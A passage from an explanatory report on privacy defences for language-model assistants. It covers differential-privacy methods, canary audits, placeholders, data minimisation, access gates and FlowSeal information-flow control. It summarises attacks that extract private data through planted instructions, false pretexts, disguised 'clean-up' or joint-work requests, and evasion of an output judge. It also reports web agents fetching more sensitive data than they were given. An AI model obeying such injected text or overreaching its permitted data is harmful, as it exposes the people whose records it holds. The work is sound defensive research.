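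The formal guarantee is also weak at these settings. The reported ε ranged from 16 to 66, and even 16 would let an observer in the five-value example become more than 99.99% certain of the secret value. Every token uses some of the privacy budget, and these paraphrases could be up to 900 tokens long. Setting δ to 0.001 also adds 6.9 to ε, regardless of the budget. Measured privacy loss stayed below the theoretical limit, but the evidence that DP-Fusion protects these details comes mostly from the failed attacks.

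DP-Fusion is more useful when sensitive details make up much of the text. In a set of 181 medical documents, they accounted for 56% of the characters, compared with 16% in the court judgments. Scrubbed paraphrases had a similarity of 0.50 to the originals, while DP-Fusion with a budget of 10 reached 0.83. On average, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against scrubbing, 17.4% against DP-Fusion and 69.1% against a plain paraphrase. However, a budget of 10 gives an ε above 2,000 for a 100-token answer, so the guarantee is meaningless. The rates for scrubbing and DP-Fusion are below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the attacks suited these documents poorly, and a better attack might recover more.

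Both methods depend on accurate labels. When an automatic tagger replaced the human labels on the court judgments, average attack success rose to 51.2% for scrubbing and to between 38.3% and 42.5% for DP-Fusion. The tagger found 96% of personal names but performed poorly on case numbers and similar codes. It is unclear why DP-Fusion did better, since both methods use the same public version, which still contains any detail the tagger missed.

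The guarantee also assumes that one group reveals nothing about another. If Marta's diagnosis and medication were in separate groups, either could reveal the other.

An operator can use DP-Fusion to limit how far instructions hidden in an untrusted document steer the answer, by labeling the document instead of a secret. In 1,000 tests, the undefended model repeated planted text 51.2% of the time, and the model using DP-Fusion with a budget of 1 or less never did.

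For much longer contexts, *DP-MIND* (2026) adds noise to the text itself, chunk by chunk. The model processes the chunks in order, carrying a compact memory from one to the next. A trusted local step then removes noise from the result.

### Auditing the guarantees with planted records

Operators often put worked examples in a prompt to show the model how to do a task, a technique called in-context learning. If the examples are patient records, differential privacy can limit how much any one record affects an answer. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) audited two methods that do this by splitting up the examples.

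In tests, the software divided 20 examples into ten pairs and asked the model the same question once with each pair, so each example could directly affect only one of the ten answers. For questions with a fixed list of answers, the first method counts how often each answer appears, adds random noise to the counts and returns the answer with the highest total. For open-ended questions, the second method averages the embeddings of the ten answers and adds noise. It then compares the result with several answers that the model wrote without any examples, and returns the one whose embedding is closest.

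In about half the runs, the auditors replaced one example with a canary, a record containing a unique string such as 64 random characters. They asked a question designed to make the model respond differently if it had seen the canary, then guessed from the output whether it was there. An accuracy of 50% means no detectable leak. The true-positive and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR) also give a lower bound on ε:

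ε ≥ max { log(TPR / FPR), log((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }

For example, an auditor who detects 60% of the canaries and raises false alarms in 10% of the other runs has shown that ε is at least log 6, or about 1.8. A system claimed to have a pure ε of 1 would fail this audit if there were enough runs to rule out chance.

Measured leakage from both methods rose with the theoretical ε but was well below it at high values. When the researchers used a single set of examples instead of several, measured leakage was close to the theoretical value, so splitting the examples provides some protection even without noise. An ordinary user would probably learn less than the auditors did, because the auditors saw the noisy counts and embeddings before the system turned them into an answer.

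According to the abstract, existing methods either leak completely or severely degrade performance. That seems too harsh a description of the first method, which reached most of its possible accuracy at a measured ε of about 0.4. But neither method matched ordinary prompting, even without noise.

Choi and colleagues used the same audit on secrecy instructions and on a GPT-5 judge that replaced any answer it flagged as a leak with "None". The judge stopped a cruder attack that asked for the private data outright. The auditors could still tell every time whether the canary was present, because the answer to the audit question was only a 1 or a 0, which contains nothing a judge could recognise as private.

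A newer method, *Private PoEtry* (2026), uses a product of experts, a technique that combines several predictions by multiplying their probabilities.

### Keeping the secret from the model that writes

If the model never receives a secret, the secret can't affect its answers, however many questions anyone asks. Scrubbing deletes sensitive details from the input, but a letter to a customer still needs the customer's name. Placeholders solve this problem by standing in for the name while the model writes the letter.

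In the bank example, software could replace "Priya Nair" with NAME_1 and "4471 9026" with ACCOUNT_1 before the model runs, and keep the real values in a separate table. The model drafts the letter with the placeholders, and the software fills in the real values before sending the letter. The draft would have been equally likely with any other account number, so ε is zero for the number itself.

The code that fills in the values has to check the recipient. Otherwise, an attacker who gets the model to write to a different address will receive the real account number. The surrounding text can also reveal what the software removed. Thareja and colleagues note that pronouns reveal a person's gender. Similarly, replacing "epilepsy" in Marta's note would do little to hide the condition if the next sentence mentioned seizures.

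Placeholders don't work when the task depends on the value they replace. For instance, a model can't find a typing error in an account number if it sees only ACCOUNT_1. Sometimes ordinary code can do the part of the task that needs the value and give the model only the result, such as Marta's restriction on night shifts.

Writing rules that specify which details each task needs takes a lot of work. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a second language model, the data minimiser, which sees the user's task and all of their data and selects the details the task requires. The model that talks to the outside party receives only this selection. The minimiser never sees the outside party's messages, so an attacker can't influence its choice. If the outside party asks for something else, the agent can refer the request to the user.

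The researchers tested this with 20 invented users, each with 26 personal details, on tasks such as booking a restaurant table. Some questions asked for a detail directly, while others added a false reason for sharing it, such as a claim that aliens had invaded. The table covers the easier part of the benchmark and shows the share of necessary details that the agent gave and the share of private details that it withheld.

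| Agent | Plain questions: given | Plain questions: withheld | False reasons: given | False reasons: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, all data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, minimised data | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, all data | 79.6% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, minimised data | 78.9% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 86.8% |

Minimising the data made little difference to privacy with plain questions but greatly improved it under attack. It also lowered Gemini Ultra's usefulness by about ten points, because the minimiser sometimes removed details the task needed. These models are long obsolete, and Gemini Ultra's scores are probably inflated because it also labelled what was private. These tests used multiple-choice questions. With open-ended questions on the full benchmark, the Gemini version withheld 84.2% of private details under attack.

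The minimiser also makes mistakes. When it received only a general subject, such as "health" or "recommendations", instead of a specific task, the share of private details withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even with plain questions. The details it selects can also reveal those it leaves out. Under attack, it left out the user's gender in 73% of the cases where gender was private, but the agent withheld it in only 39% of open-ended answers. The researchers point out that a model can guess gender from an email address.

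Keeping sensitive data out of the prompt is also not enough if the agent can fetch it again. *GapLeak* (2026) studies web agents that lack information they need. The agents turned to more sensitive sources that they could still access, and manipulated guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had collected. Instructions to use as little data as possible only partly reduced these disclosures, and also lowered task success. An operator therefore has to restrict the agent's permissions as well as the sensitive data in its prompt.

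### Checking access before retrieval

Thornton and colleagues enforce such permissions with a gate between the assistant and the document store. A search produces a list of document identifiers, and the gate checks each one against the requester's role, the capacity in which they are acting, and their assigned patients. The system then fetches only the permitted documents. The check comes before the search ranks documents by their content, because even the order of the results could reveal information. The gate does not use the wording of the request, so rephrasing it cannot change the gate's decision.

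In the synthetic clinic, the gate applied the written policy correctly to every request, as ordinary code should, so any remaining errors come from the policy or the labels. The study didn't measure whether an assistant could complete its tasks with the permitted documents. Its closest measure of usefulness is how often the gate wrongly refused a document.

When language models wrote the labels, the gate released between 9 and 64 documents that the original policy withheld, and refused between 26 and 100 of the 259 requests it should have allowed, depending on the model. The models correctly identified how sensitive a document was 78% to 86% of the time, but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80% of documents, because a document's text doesn't specify who may read it.

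The researchers had each model label the same documents five times, and between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any of the five sets of labels. Only one person wrote the reference labels, so another expert might agree with a model in some cases, but this doesn't explain why a model's labels changed between runs. The researchers suggest that models could draft document descriptions while an accountable person approves the access lists.

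The labels also apply to whole documents, which is too coarse for Marta's note. The restriction on night shifts and the diagnosis are in the same sentence, so the gate has to release both or neither. HR could store the restriction as a separate document with its own label.

### Labels that follow the data

An access check at the document store doesn't control what the assistant does with a document after reading it. A doctor with access to a patient's record might ask the assistant to write to an employer who isn't allowed to see it. Information-flow control covers this case by labeling data and checking the labels each time data leaves the system.

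Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built such a system, called FlowSeal, for personal agents:

1. Each sensitive record has a label with its owner and permitted recipients. The software can take these from contact lists and document permissions, or the owner can enter them.
2. When the agent reads a record, the software treats everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly derived from it. A summary of two records needs permission for both.
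3. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It lets the call through if the owner has approved the recipient and refuses it if the owner has blocked them.
4. For any other recipient, a content checker compares the proposed output with the protected records and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". After a block, the agent can ask the owner for permission.

If ℓ(x) and ℓ(d) are the security levels of the output x and the destination d, the rule is

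release x to d only if ℓ(x) ≤ ℓ(d), or the checker returns "SAFE"

FlowSeal provably prevents protected information from reaching an unauthorised recipient unless the checker makes a mistake. But the checker is itself a language model. Once the agent has read one sensitive record, every message to an unfamiliar recipient depends on the checker's verdict, so FlowSeal still relies on a form of output filtering. It improves on an ordinary judge because the agent can't skip the check and the checker doesn't see the conversation in which an attacker has presented the disclosure as something else.

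The main tests put an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 through 105 scenarios, three times each. The researchers designed three new attacks. One presents the disclosure as joint work on a shared document. Another asks the agent to clean up a list of true and false entries, so that the entries it keeps reveal which are true. The third makes the request in one channel and collects the information in another. The first three columns of the table show the share of sensitive items that leaked.

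| Defence | Joint work | Clean-up | Split channels | Ordinary tasks completed | Authorised disclosures completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rules in the prompt | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Stricter consent procedure in the prompt | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| Output filter using a language model | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

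FlowSeal leaked far less than the other defences and completed almost as many ordinary tasks as the best of them, but none of those tasks needed sensitive information. In a separate test, the requester had a legitimate need for the data and the owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of these disclosures, about half the rate of the prompt-based defences, partly because the agent asked for consent less often. This result is more relevant for an assistant that must pass medical records to the right people.

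Further tests with the joint-work attack show that both task completion and leakage depend heavily on the checker. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unfamiliar recipient, the agent completed no ordinary tasks, and the measured leak rate was still 1.3%, so small differences between rates this low mean little. With every such message allowed, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks but leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items.

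In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack obtained 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent whose defence used a language model to judge each flow. It obtained none from an agent protected by FlowSeal. The test counted only verbatim copies.

Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their results don't show how FlowSeal would handle an attack like EchoLeak. The checker would also probably miss a statistical leak. A strict rule without a checker would block a message containing one, along with everything else the agent wrote to that recipient.

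Labels also have to change when the set of people who may receive the data changes. If Marta agrees that her manager should know about her epilepsy, someone has to add the manager to the record's label, and remove them if they move to another team. The change also has to reach every summary or stored memory that the assistant has derived from the record. Shared pages are harder to handle, because new people may join a page after the software has approved it as a destination. Consent for one record also mustn't extend to others. FlowSeal's formal description always permits writes to trusted recipients but limits the owner's consent to particular records, so an operator would need to store approvals separately for each record.
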